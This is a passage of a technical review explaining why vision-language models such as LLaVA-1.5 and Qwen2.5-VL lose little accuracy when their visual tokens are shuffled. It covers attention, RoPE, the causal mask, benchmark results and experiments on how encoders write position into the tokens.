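# Why Language Models Tolerate Shuffled Visual Tokens: Internal Explanations

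## What shuffling changes inside a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes an image and a piece of text, usually a question, and replies in text. Most open models of this kind join a vision encoder, a network that turns the image into a list of vectors, to a language model that receives those vectors as if they were words. The order of the image vectors often barely matters, even though word order matters a great deal to a language model. In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly shuffled the image vectors of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 2.7 percentage points on four benchmarks. Explaining that tolerance requires knowing what shuffling changes and what it leaves the same.

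### From pixels to visual tokens

Liu, Li and colleagues introduced LLaVA-1.5 in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). It has one of the simplest designs for a vision-language model, with an encoder, a projector and a language backbone.

The encoder is CLIP ViT-L, a vision transformer that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. It divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. Each patch becomes a vector, and these vectors exchange information in every direction over 24 layers. The encoder also gives each patch an encoder position code, which here is a learned vector for its place in the grid. The output for each patch therefore reflects the patch's surroundings and, to some degree, its place.

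The projector, a small two-layer network, separately converts each vector to the width of the language model's word embeddings (the vectors that stand for words). Its 576 outputs, the visual tokens, enter the language backbone, Vicuna-7B, which generates its answer one token at a time. Vicuna-7B has 32 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026).

A language model takes its input as a sequence, so LLaVA-1.5 flattens the grid of image patches row by row. Counting from zero, the patch in row r and column c goes to position 24r + c among the visual tokens. Horizontal neighbours end up one position apart and vertical neighbours 24 apart. The last patch of one row comes immediately before the first patch of the next, although the two are at opposite edges of the picture. A short fixed instruction comes before the visual tokens, and the question comes after them.

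Shuffling is a little more complicated in newer models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL merges each block of four neighbouring patches into one visual token (*Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Its successor, Qwen3-VL, also takes features from three levels of the encoder and injects them into several layers of the backbone (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Anyone who shuffles Qwen3-VL's visual tokens has to apply the same permutation to the injected features, or features from one patch will be combined with the vector of another.

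### Attention, the causal mask and position ids

The backbone is a transformer, an architecture from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward step, which transforms the vector at each position separately. For attention, every position i computes three vectors from its current state: a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The score between positions i and j is

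s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d,

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. A softmax then turns the scores of position i into weights that sum to one,

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im),

and the output for position i is the weighted sum of the values, Σ_j a_ij v_j. The layer adds this output, after one more linear map, to the state at i. Many such computations, called heads, run side by side in each layer.

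A language model has to predict each word from the words before it, so a causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. In the formula, the mask sets s_ij to minus infinity wherever j comes after i, which makes the weight zero. When a model places the image before the question, every position in the question can attend to every visual token, but no visual token can attend to the question. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seeing is Understanding* that the backbone therefore processes the visual tokens the same way whatever the user asks.

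Nothing in the scores so far refers to distance. Most current language models supply it with rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, proposed. Every token has a position id, in the plain case its count from the start of the sequence. RoPE cuts queries and keys into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and turns it about the origin by an angle proportional to the position id. Each pair has its own speed. If R(m) stands for all the rotations at id m, a query at m and a key at n give

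(R(m)q) · (R(n)k) = qᵀ R(n − m) k,

so the score depends on the two ids only through their difference. With a base frequency setting of 10,000 and 128 numbers per head, both common choices, the fastest pair turns by one radian per step. The slowest turns by less than four degrees over the whole span of 576 visual tokens. Moving a token thus changes the fast pairs almost arbitrarily and leaves the slow ones nearly alone.

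Numbering tokens in a single sequence suits text better than it suits an image grid. The Qwen-VL models therefore use a multi-axis RoPE, which gives each token three position ids, for time, height and width. As *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) formulates it, the model splits each query and key into three chunks and rotates each chunk by its own id. All visual tokens of one image share the same time id, and their height and width ids are their row and column. Two vertically adjacent tokens therefore differ by one in height id and have the same width id, however wide the grid is. A text token has the same id on all three axes, so for text the scheme is equivalent to ordinary RoPE.

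The effect of shuffling also depends on which rotation speeds the model assigns to each axis. Qwen2.5-VL assigns the width ids to the slowest pairs, and Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* that editing those ids changes the angles only slightly. Qwen3-VL interleaves the three axes across fast and slow pairs, a change its developers made for long videos. Swapping two columns is therefore a stronger intervention in Qwen3-VL, and the same null result would be better evidence there.

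### What a token shuffle moves

In a token shuffle, the experimenter lets the encoder finish and then randomly reorders the visual tokens among their 576 positions in the input sequence. In *TIVS*, Qiao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe this as replacing Z with ΠZ, where Z is a matrix with one token vector per row and Π is a permutation matrix. The vectors themselves stay the same, as do their mean and covariance, and only their order changes. Qiao and colleagues permute before the projector and Qi and colleagues after it, but the two procedures give the same result if the projector handles each vector separately.

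In LLaVA-1.5, the top-left patch of an image normally occupies the first visual position, 576 steps before the first token after the image. Shuffling may move it to the last visual position, one step before that token. Its vector then gets a different position id, so RoPE rotates its key by different angles, which changes its attention score for every query that can attend to it.

Shuffling also changes which visual tokens come before each patch. In the normal order, a patch follows all the rows above it and the patches to its left, so the top-left patch has no visual tokens before it and the bottom-right patch has 575. After a random shuffle, a patch has an average of 287.5 visual tokens before it, from anywhere in the image. For any two patches, the shuffle has an even chance of reversing which one can attend to the other.

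Shuffling does not change the visual tokens' vectors. The encoder processed the image before the shuffle, with every patch in its proper place, so each token keeps whatever its neighbours and its encoder position code contributed. The question still starts at the same position id and comes after all 576 visual tokens, so the causal mask still allows it to attend to all of them.

In LLaVA-1.5, a token's position id is its index in the sequence, so moving a token normally changes its id too, but experimenters can separate the two. Cui and colleagues permute the ids of the visual tokens without moving the tokens, and in other runs reorder the tokens. In Qwen2.5-VL, permuting ids within the image doesn't change the largest id, so the ids of the text that follows stay the same. "Shuffling the tokens" of a Qwen model is therefore ambiguous until the experimenter says whether each vector keeps its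 own row and column ids or takes those of its new place in the sequence. If it keeps them, every RoPE offset stays the same and only the order under the causal mask changes.

A patch shuffle acts earlier, cutting the image into pieces and rearranging them before the encoder runs. The encoder then computes each vector among the wrong neighbours and attaches the position code of the wrong place, so the backbone can recover the original layout only from clues in the content. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Large Language and Vision Models*, ran both kinds of test, using grids of 2, 4, 8 and 14 pieces a side for the patch shuffle. In a 336-pixel image, an 8 by 8 cut gives pieces exactly three patches wide, and most patches keep some true neighbours. A 14 by 14 cut gives 24-pixel pieces, which do not line up with the 14-pixel patches, so seams run through the patches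 themselves. LLaVA-OneVision, a later model of the LLaVA family, was sensitive to patch shuffles on mathematical figures and diagrams, whereas LLaVA-1.5 lost little on the mathematical figures. Neither result is strong evidence of how the backbone treats order, since the shuffle does its damage before the backbone receives the vectors.

### Why a single attention readout can ignore order

If attention scores depended only on content, with no RoPE, shuffling the visual tokens would not change a text token's attention output in a given layer. Each visual token would keep its key and value when it moved, so its score would stay the same. The softmax denominator and the weighted sum of values would add up the same terms in a different order.

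Zuo and Guerzhoy (2024) make the same argument for text in *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers*. They explain that swapping two earlier inputs swaps their attention weights and outputs but does not change the output at the last position.

Suppose the question is about a cup and the image has four visual tokens, one of which shows the cup. The attention scores are 2 for the cup token and 0 for each of the others. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1, 1 and 1, so the cup token receives 7.39 / 10.39 = 0.71 of the attention weight in any position.

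Now let position count, and add a bonus of 0.5 to the score of whichever token sits in the last seat. With the cup there, its score is 2.5 and its weight rises to 0.80. With the cup anywhere else, an irrelevant token collects the bonus and the cup's weight falls to 0.67. The order now matters, yet the cup dominates the readout in both cases. How much it matters depends on how far the cup's score leads the others:

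| Lead of the cup's score | No bonus, any seat | Bonus, cup in last seat | Bonus, cup elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.991 |

When content does not distinguish the tokens, position decides. When content distinguishes them sharply, the same bonus is almost invisible.

With 576 tokens, a single patch would need a larger lead than the example suggests. A lead of 2 would give it about 0.013 of the weight, and it would need a lead of about 6.4 to receive half. Most objects cover many patches, though, so their combined weight would be larger. Unlike a fixed bonus, RoPE can raise or lower a score, by an amount that depends on the query and the key as well as on the distance.

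### Why stacked layers break the exact invariance

*On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) proves by induction that in a transformer with neither position encodings nor a mask, permuting the inputs only permutes the outputs, however many layers there are. The proof does not carry over to a language backbone, because a causal mask breaks the induction even without position encodings.

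The reason is that visual tokens also update one another. Suppose four visual tokens enter in the order A, B, C, D, with equal attention scores and no RoPE, and each layer adds the average of the visible visual tokens to a token's state. In the first layer, A can attend only to itself, B averages A and B, and D averages all four. A text token after them reads the plain average of the four, which is the same in any order. In the second layer, the text token averages the updated states. The first layer has added A to all four states but D only to its own, so A makes up 39% of the second readout and D 16%. Reversing the token order swaps these percentages.

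*Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (Irie, 2025) states the general result that a model with more than one causal layer can tell reordered inputs apart without explicit position encodings, while a model with only one needs them.

*Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) shows that the internal states of trained causal text models, with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, contain each token's approximate position even though nothing in the input supplies it. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, found some position information even before training. Neighbouring positions average over nearly the same preceding tokens, so their states are similar. In untrained six-layer models on a digit-reversal task,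 the closer of two positions to a given position had the more similar vector in 49% of comparisons at the input, which is chance level, and in 97% after one layer.

The mask also affects the softmax denominator, which sums over more terms at later positions. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) found that, in three text-only models, traces of absolute position in the attention scores and weights concentrate in the first five positions and become small after about 25. A question that follows 576 visual tokens lies far beyond that range, so this effect is probably minor for the text, but the same argument does not cover the updates among visual tokens.

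RoPE and the mask can also have opposite effects. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) analyses a simplified two-dimensional case in which RoPE weakens attention to distant tokens within a layer, while the mask increases the influence of early tokens as layers accumulate. A visual token that moves from the last position to the first would lose attention because of RoPE but gain influence because of the mask. Some of the tolerance could in principle come from these effects cancelling out rather than from insensitivity to order.

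Real models are not exactly invariant to shuffling. Qiao and colleagues shuffled the visual tokens of TinyLLaVA, a small relative of LLaVA, on 192 yes-or-no questions about objects in images. Average accuracy changed by 0.17 points, but 4.69% of the individual answers flipped. Token order therefore affects the output through altered RoPE offsets, altered updates among the visual tokens, or both. The architecture sets no useful upper limit on either, which leaves the question of which effects are small in trained models, and why.

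## How much accuracy survives shuffling

In 2024, Lee and colleagues shuffled the visual tokens of three LLaVA models and measured the effect on ten benchmarks. LLaVA-1.5 lost less than 4 points on each. The two later models, LLaVA-NeXT-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B, each lost more than 30 points on questions about charts.

### Ten benchmarks and three models

Each cell gives the score with ordered tokens, then the score with shuffled tokens.

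| Benchmark | Content | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP | Image pairs that CLIP confuses | 34.67 → 36.00 | 36.67 → 37.33 | 60.67 → 59.33 |
| Q-Bench | Image quality | 59.73 → 59.60 | 63.55 → 62.54 | 77.26 → 76.99 |
| MME | Mixed yes-or-no questions | 1850.07 → 1874.60 | 1874.42 → 1890.19 | 1982.5 → 1964.3 |
| MMStar | Mixed multiple-choice questions | 34.20 → 33.33 | 37.80 → 36.87 | 59.87 → 54.93 |
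| MM-Vet | Open questions needing several skills | 31.50 → 30.40 | 43.50 → 43.40 | 57.80 → 47.60 |
| LLaVA-W | Open description and conversation | 67.50 → 66.20 | 75.50 → 75.80 | 87.40 → 82.30 |
| MathVista | Mathematics with figures | 24.70 → 21.20 | 32.00 → 21.70 | 61.80 → 53.50 |
| SQA-IMG | School science with images | 65.59 → 65.44 | 62.12 → 62.12 | 94.00 → 89.24 |
| ChartQA | Charts | 16.92 → 14.08 | 66.06 → 34.55 | 93.52 → 58.26 |
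| AI2D | Science diagrams | 53.34 → 52.69 | 64.02 → 64.02 | 81.25 → 75.58 |

Lee and colleagues report average losses of 0.59 points for LLaVA-1.5, 2.71 for LLaVA-NeXT and 9.40 for LLaVA-OneVision. These averages are hard to interpret because they include MME, which has scores near 1,900, while the other nine benchmarks run from 0 to 100. LLaVA-1.5 gained 24.53 points on MME, so its ten reported changes average to a gain of 1.53, not a loss of 0.59. Without MME, the mean losses are 1.0, 4.8 and 8.4 points.

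Charts account for much of the remaining loss. Without ChartQA as well, the mean losses fall to 0.8, 1.4 and 5.1 points. LLaVA-NeXT's losses are almost entirely on charts and mathematical figures, and its average loss on the other seven benchmarks was 0.15 points.

LLaVA-1.5's small loss on charts is weak evidence of tolerance, because the model could hardly read charts even before shuffling. Its instruction data contained no charts, diagrams or mathematical figures, and it scored 17% on ChartQA before shuffling. Relative to their original scores, LLaVA-1.5 lost about a sixth, LLaVA-OneVision more than a third and LLaVA-NeXT nearly half.

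LLaVA-OneVision also lost 10 points on MM-Vet and about 5 on several other benchmarks. Lee and colleagues point to its larger number of visual tokens, 729 against 576 for LLaVA-1.5, but the two models also differ in encoder, backbone and training data. In addition, LLaVA-OneVision, like LLaVA-NeXT, can split a large image into tiles that the encoder processes separately, so a token's encoder position code gives its place within a tile but doesn't identify the tile. The comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences. Even with shuffled tokens, LLaVA-OneVision outscored the other two models with ordered tokens on every benchmark except ChartQA.

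Qi and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on four benchmarks of mostly everyday photographs. Shuffling the visual tokens lowered accuracy on VQAv2, a large set of general questions, from 78.2% to 77.35%. On POPE, which consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture, accuracy fell from 87.3% to 87.1%. It fell most on GQA, whose questions often involve attributes and relations between objects, from 61.36% to 58.62%.

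The most surprising of the four results is for CV-Bench 2D, whose questions cover counts and relative positions. Accuracy fell by only 0.33 points, from 56.59% to 56.26%. Taken alone, this could mean that the model can still locate objects after a shuffle. It could also mean that the model used little positional information before the shuffle, which is plausible given a starting score of only 57%.

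### Changed answers behind a stable average

A model's average accuracy can stay stable under shuffling even when some of its answers change. In a test by Qiao and colleagues, shuffling the visual tokens flipped 4.69% of TinyLLaVA's answers, averaged over three shuffles. The test used 192 questions from POPE about 32 photographs. TinyLLaVA, which has a 1.1-billion-parameter backbone, answered 79.17% of them correctly with ordered tokens.

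Changed answers can cancel out. On a yes-or-no question, every change turns a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. If b answers go from right to wrong and g from wrong to right, out of M in total, then

change in accuracy = (g − b) / M,

share of answers changed = (g + b) / M.

Three shuffles of 192 questions give 576 answers. The published rates correspond to 27 changed answers (b = 14, g = 13), so the net change in accuracy is one answer in 576.

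After shuffling, 11% of TinyLLaVA's wrong answers became right (13 of 120), while 3% of its right answers became wrong (14 of 456). This would be expected if shuffling mostly changes answers the model was unsure of, since models tend to be less certain when they are wrong. But the counts are small and do not rule out other explanations.

The true accuracy loss is also fairly uncertain. Qiao and colleagues give a 95% interval from −3.47 to +3.30 points for the change in accuracy, resampling whole images because questions about the same image are not independent. That interval includes a loss as large as the one on GQA.

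On these questions, shuffling the whole image sequence changed about as many of TinyLLaVA's answers as a mild loss of numerical precision did. When Qiao and colleagues left the tokens in order but rounded their numbers to 8 bits, or 256 levels, 3.65% of answers changed and accuracy fell by 0.52 points. Rounding to 6 bits changed a third of the answers and lowered accuracy by 13.54 points.

Replacing the vectors lowered accuracy far more than shuffling them. In one condition, Qiao and colleagues drew random vectors with the same mean and variance in each channel as the image's real tokens, and accuracy fell by 25.0 points to 54%. In another, the random vectors also followed the 64 strongest patterns of variation among the real tokens, and accuracy fell by 28.1 points to 51%. Both results are close to guessing. A stricter version mixed the real tokens with one another while preserving their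 mean and full covariance exactly. On a subset of 48 questions, this lowered accuracy from 87.5% to 47.9%.

TinyLLaVA therefore needs the individual vectors, or something close to them, not just their overall statistics. However, artificial vectors may disrupt a model's processing as well as remove information, so the accuracy losses do not measure the effect of missing information alone.

Tests on other models and tasks were too small to settle much. On the 48-question POPE subset, TinyLLaVA answered two fewer questions correctly after shuffling, the very small SmolVLM-256M answered two more, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered the same number. TinyLLaVA's correct answers fell from 32 to 29 on 48 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, a general test of visual skills, and stayed at 8 on 48 ChartQA questions. TinyLLaVA, like LLaVA-1.5, had very little chart ability to lose, so its ChartQA result does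 not contradict the heavy chart losses of the larger LLaVA models.

### Training with shuffled tokens

All of these experiments shuffle the tokens after training. A different test is to train a model without a reliable token order and measure its accuracy. *Pts3D-LLM* (2025) comes close to this with a model built on LLaVA-Video 7B that answers questions about indoor 3D scenes. The model receives 32 views of a room as 6,272 visual tokens. Each token combines image features, features of the 3D surface and an explicit encoding of its location in the room.

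The model scored 101.1 overall with its visual tokens in their normal order, frame by frame and patch by patch, and 97.0 with them in a random order that changed at every forward pass, apparently in training as well as in testing. The overall score averages nine metrics, each measured relative to an earlier system whose score counts as 100. The 4.1-point drop is several times the variation between training runs, which was below 1 point. Scores fell in all three kinds of task: locating objects, describing them and answering questions.

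This loss is notable because every token states its own location. One might expect such a model to have no use for the order of the sequence. A second experiment in *Pts3D-LLM* offers a clue about what order can add. It used 4,096 tokens sampled from the scene and compared several ways of arranging them:

| Arrangement | Overall score | Object descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped by detected object | 100.5 | 100.0 |
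| Original patch order | 98.9 | 96.6 |
| Random at every pass | 94.3 | 84.9 |

Grouping tokens by object indicates which ones belong together, which location alone does not always reveal. Order can therefore carry useful information beyond where each patch was. The description score under random order varied widely between runs (standard deviation 8.36), so the size of its loss is uncertain.

The two kinds of test also measure different things. The 3D model was trained on several tasks that depend heavily on location, using thousands of tokens from many overlapping views, while LLaVA-1.5 usually answers questions about one photograph. A consistent token order can help during training even if a finished model is barely affected by losing it on easier questions.

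### How much layout the benchmarks require

The losses may be small because most benchmark questions can be answered without knowing where anything is in the image, and shuffling removes information the model did not need.

Qi and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 with fewer visual tokens, averaging the projector's outputs to reduce the original 576 tokens to 256, 64, 16 or 1. Even with one token per image, accuracy on GQA, CV-Bench 2D and POPE fell by at most 8.5 points.

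Averaging the tokens gives the same result in any order, so shuffling them first cannot affect the one-token model. Its score therefore shows how well a model can do without order information. On these three benchmarks, sequence order can hardly add more than 8.5 points for a model like LLaVA-1.5, and it probably adds less, because averaging also destroys most of the detail in the 576 vectors. The shuffling losses of 0.2 to 2.7 points are well within that limit.

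Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, deleted tokens at random instead of averaging them. Removing 75% of the visual tokens, which leaves LLaVA-1.5 with 144, lowered POPE accuracy by only about 3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B did not decline steadily, and both scored slightly higher with a quarter of their tokens missing. According to the paper's supplement, they deleted the tokens after the projector, where Qi and colleagues also did their shuffling. By then the encoder has spread information between patches, so the surviving tokens may contain traces of the deleted ones.

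Besides neighbouring patches, a general impression of the scene is often enough to answer a question, since a kitchen makes a sink likely. Lan and colleagues also took POPE questions for which the correct answer was yes and edited the object out of the picture. LLaVA-1.5 answered yes to 97% of them with the original images, 87% with the object's pixels blacked out, and 71% with the whole box around the object blacked out. When an image editor replaced the object with an unrelated one, the model still answered yes to 63%, although the right answer was now no. Models do use the picture, because all seven in the study fell to near chance without any image.

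POPE is therefore a poor test of whether a model can locate objects. Several of the shuffling experiments use it, and their tiny accuracy losses on it would be unsurprising even if shuffling erased the layout completely.

Not every benchmark is so undemanding. Lee and colleagues asked LLaVA-OneVision to caption each image in MMVP and MathVista, and then had an image generator draw a new picture from the caption. The substitute preserves the gist of the original and loses most of its detail. Comparing it with the token shuffle separates a need for detail from a need for order:

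| Benchmark and model | Original | Shuffled tokens | Substitute image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMVP, LLaVA-1.5 | 34.7 | 36.0 | 20.7 |
| MMVP, LLaVA-NeXT | 36.7 | 37.3 | 16.7 |
| MMVP, LLaVA-OneVision | 60.7 | 59.3 | 37.3 |
| MathVista, LLaVA-1.5 | 24.7 | 21.2 | 22.9 |
| MathVista, LLaVA-NeXT | 32.0 | 21.7 | 27.7 |
| MathVista, LLaVA-OneVision | 61.8 | 53.5 | 37.0 |

The gist of a picture is not enough for MMVP. LLaVA-OneVision lost 23 points there with substitute images but about 1 point with shuffled tokens, so it can still extract the details it needs when the tokens arrive in random order. On MathVista, shuffling lowered its score about a third as much as replacing the picture did.

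On MathVista, LLaVA-1.5 scored nearly as well with substitute pictures as with real ones, and Lee and colleagues found that it answered "1" to 81% of the free-form questions. It was barely using the details of the figures, so no kind of shuffle could lower its score much. This explains why a patch shuffle made little difference to its score but lowered that of LLaVA-OneVision, which does use the figures.

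LLaVA-NeXT is an exception to this pattern. Like LLaVA-1.5, it lost little on MathVista under a patch shuffle, but its accuracy fell 10.3 points under a token shuffle, more than when the picture was replaced altogether. A patch shuffle keeps the encoder position codes in the order used to train the backbone, while a token shuffle changes that order. The larger loss from the token shuffle suggests that the unfamiliar order itself reduced accuracy, beyond any effect of losing the layout. This evidence is weak because it comes from one model on one benchmark, and the model answered "1" to half the free-form questions.

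### What the benchmarks leave unexplained

The deflationary explanation accounts for most of the near-zero results on photographs, but it explains much less about why the backbone tolerates shuffled input.

Compressing visual tokens and retraining the model shows what a benchmark requires, which can be far less than what an existing model relies on. Qi and colleagues retrained a model to read an averaged token and found that it could answer most POPE questions from the mean alone. Without such retraining, TinyLLaVA did no better than guessing when Qiao and colleagues mixed its tokens, even though the mixing left their mean unchanged.

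The token shuffle, like the mixing, is applied after training, so the model has no chance to adapt to it. LLaVA-1.5 was trained only on visual tokens in row order, and a shuffle gives nearly all of them new position ids and new predecessors. This could have made the model produce nonsense even on questions that don't depend on layout. Its near-normal answers therefore need an explanation based on how the model works, even if the questions are easy.

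Lee and colleagues suggest that training explains why the models tolerate shuffling. A language model learns to predict each next word, which directly rewards tracking word order. During visual instruction training, the error signal comes mainly from the text of the answer. The backbone never has to predict the next patch, and it may learn to treat the image as a whole. They do not test this hypothesis. It also fits poorly with their own chart results, since LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision train on text answers too and yet depend heavily on order when they read charts.

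Shuffled models still answer many questions that seem to need layout, which is a further difficulty for the deflationary view. LLaVA-OneVision kept 58% accuracy on ChartQA. To find the value of a particular bar, a model usually has to connect the bar with its label and with either a printed number or the axis. So many correct answers would be hard to explain if shuffling removed all information about position. Some chart questions can be answered without recovering the layout, for instance when the label and the number are close enough together for one token to contain both, so 58% is an upper limit on how often the model recovered it.

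Questions that can't be answered from general knowledge or from knowing which objects are in the image would be better evidence. Qi and colleagues built a benchmark of this kind, called 2DS, with 500 synthetic images and 3,000 questions. Each image contains two to six coloured shapes, and the same shapes recur in different positions within each set of images. A typical question is whether the circle is below the square. A model that still answered these questions correctly after a shuffle would have to be getting the positions from somewhere other than the order of the tokens.

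The same applies to tasks that require an object's coordinates, which none of the photograph and chart benchmarks above include. The averaged-token experiment is also inconclusive, because Qi and colleagues averaged the tokens after the encoder had run, so even the single remaining vector could contain some layout information.

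## How the vision encoder writes position into each visual token

Shuffling the tokens doesn't change their vectors, so the language backbone could still recover a patch's original location if the encoder has stored it in the patch's vector. Experiments on several open models show that the backbone can do this, and that answers about left and right depend much more on this stored location than on token order. However, some models fail to give an object's exact coordinates once the position ids are wrong.

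### From position code to vector

Vision encoders mark position in two main ways. One, used by LLaVA-1.5's encoder, is to add learned position vectors to the patches' content vectors before the first layer. Every layer then adds its result to its input, so the position vector can reach the output unless something cancels or outweighs it. In *Reading Images Like Texts*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) plotted the position vectors of LLaVA-1.5-7B on a plane, with similar vectors close together. The plot showed distinct rows and columns, even though the encoder numbers the patches in a single sequence. The learned position vectors of InternVL-2.5-8B, another open model, had the same structure.

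The encoders of Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL add no such vector. They use a two-dimensional RoPE, which rotates one part of each query and key according to the patch's column and another part according to its row. These rotations affect only the attention scores, so position has to enter the output indirectly. Li and colleagues work through a reduced case with two patches, where patch A lies m columns to the left or right of patch B. If we leave out the softmax, A's attention output contains B's value vector multiplied by a score. The horizontal part of that score is

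a cos(mθ) + b sin(mθ) if A is on the left,

a cos(mθ) − b sin(mθ) if A is on the right,

where θ is the rotation per column, and a and b are numbers computed from A's query and B's key. Suppose a is 1, b is 0.5 and the angle mθ is 0.5 radians. A then takes in 1.12 times B's value vector if it is on the left, but only 0.64 times if it is on the right. The side on which A lies has become a difference in A's own vector, and it stays there wherever the vector goes next. Vertical offsets change a separate term of the score.

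Li and colleagues checked this in a real model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using photographs of object pairs. They subtracted one object's average token from the other's. The differences for "left" and "right" pointed in opposite directions, and those for "in front" and "behind" lay along a roughly perpendicular axis. The pattern broke down when they removed RoPE from the encoder.

The two kinds of code enter the vectors at different times. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, traced both codes through the encoders of Google's Gemma-3-4B, which uses learned position vectors, and Qwen2-VL-7B, which uses two-dimensional RoPE. Their images showed three coloured squares in a row. At each layer they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a vector, to tell whether a token belonged to the left,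 middle or right square. They then applied the probe to background tokens. The background columns below give the average probability the probe assigned to a square's label for tokens directly above or below that square, and for tokens elsewhere.

| Encoder layer | Gemma-3, accuracy on squares | Gemma-3, background (same column / elsewhere) | Qwen2-VL, accuracy on squares | Qwen2-VL, background (same column / elsewhere) |
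|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.90 / 0.20 | 29% | 0.33 / 0.33 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.67 / 0.24 | 91% | 0.65 / 0.27 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.76 / 0.23 | 100% | 0.74 / 0.25 |

Gemma's vectors contain position information before any attention. For Qwen's vectors, position can initially be decoded only at chance level, but they acquire this information over the first five to ten layers, as expected from the derivation.

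### Mirroring the encoder's code

A probe can show that the vectors contain location, but not that the model uses it. Enhao Cui and colleagues (a different group from Kelly Cui's team above) tested whether the model uses it by giving the encoder false positions. They left every pixel in place and replaced each patch's column number w with W − 1 − w, where W is the number of columns, so a patch at the left edge gets the code for the right edge. For encoders with learned position vectors, they reassigned the vectors in the same way. A model that relies on the code should answer as though the image had been flipped left to right.

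The models did that on most of the 383 left-right questions in CV-Bench. The last two rows of the table cover only the questions that a model answers correctly for both the original and the flipped image, which the study calls geometry-consistent.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-4B | InternVL3-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as for the flipped image, no edit | 8.6% | 6.3% | 19.8% |
| Same answer as for the flipped image, encoder columns mirrored | 93.2% | 89.6% | 84.3% |
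| Answers changed, encoder columns mirrored | 95.4% | 93.9% | 88.5% |
| Answers changed, language-side width ids mirrored | 0.3% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

Mirroring the encoder's columns changed only 3% to 8% of these models' geometry-consistent answers about above and below, so the effect is largely limited to the horizontal axis. A converse experiment flipped the pixels but restored the original column codes on both the encoder and the language side. On 76% to 91% of the questions, the answer moved away from the flipped-image answer and so followed the position codes, even though the content and order of the tokens were both mirrored.

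With only two options, though, any disturbance that changes an answer also produces the "flipped" answer. Enhao Cui and colleagues therefore tried rearrangements that are not mirror images. A half-grid shift moves every column code by half the width of the image and wraps it around at the edge. It changed 78% to 84% of the geometry-consistent answers across four models, the three in the table and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The shift reverses the order of two objects on opposite sides of the midline, which could explain part of the effect. But in InternVL3-2B, the shift changed a larger share of answers when it kept the objects in order (97%) than when it reversed them (83%).

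Randomly rearranging the columns is a better test of whether the order of the objects matters. Rearrangements that reversed the two objects changed the answer 19 to 31 percentage points more often than those that kept their order. Rearrangements that kept the order still changed 17% to 44% of answers, so disruption accounts for a considerable share of the changes.

The What'sUp benchmark photographs the same objects in controlled arrangements and has more answer options (left, right, on and under), so it can show the direction in which an answer changes. Mirroring the encoder's columns moved 72% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's geometry-consistent left-right answers to the opposite side, 91% of Qwen3-VL-4B's and 95% of InternVL3-2B's. When random rearrangements changed an answer in the Qwen models, the new answer was usually not the opposite side. The half-grid shift also often produced the opposite side,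 so this result shows that answers follow a coherent change of location, not that they track a mirror image in particular.

The edit also has side effects. When shown one printed word with the columns mirrored, the models never read it correctly, but about a third of their attempts began with the word's last letters in reverse order. Counting accuracy fell by 16 and 18 points in the two Qwen2.5-VL models, although mirroring an image should not change how many objects it contains.

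Some encoder layers contribute more than others. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder has four global layers, in which each patch can attend to the whole image, and 28 windowed layers, in which each patch can attend only to patches in the same small window. In the 7B model, mirroring the columns in only the global layers changed 95.4% of the geometry-consistent answers, the same share as mirroring them in every layer. Mirroring them in only the windowed layers changed 6.7%, while mirroring them in only the last global layer changed 72.5%. These figures show which layers' rotations affect the output most, but not where location first appears. Location can be readable in early layers, as it is in Qwen2-VL, even if the form in which the backbone receives it depends on a late layer.

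### Ids and seats in the language backbone

The language backbone could get a visual token's location from its position id or from its place in the sequence, which determines what the token can attend to under the causal mask. Enhao Cui and colleagues tested these separately, leaving intact the position information that the encoder writes into each token. Mirroring the width ids changed at most 2.8% of the geometry-consistent left-right answers in any model or setting they tried.

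This is weak evidence in Qwen2.5-VL because the model's width ids barely affect the rotations. For an image 36 tokens wide, the mirror changes no angle by more than 0.0062 radians. InternVL3-2B is a better test because its backbone numbers tokens in a single sequence and uses every rotation speed. The mirror changed its angles by 0.32 radians on average but altered only 2.5% of its answers. The edit is also stronger in Qwen3-VL-4B than in Qwen2.5-VL, and its effect was similarly small.

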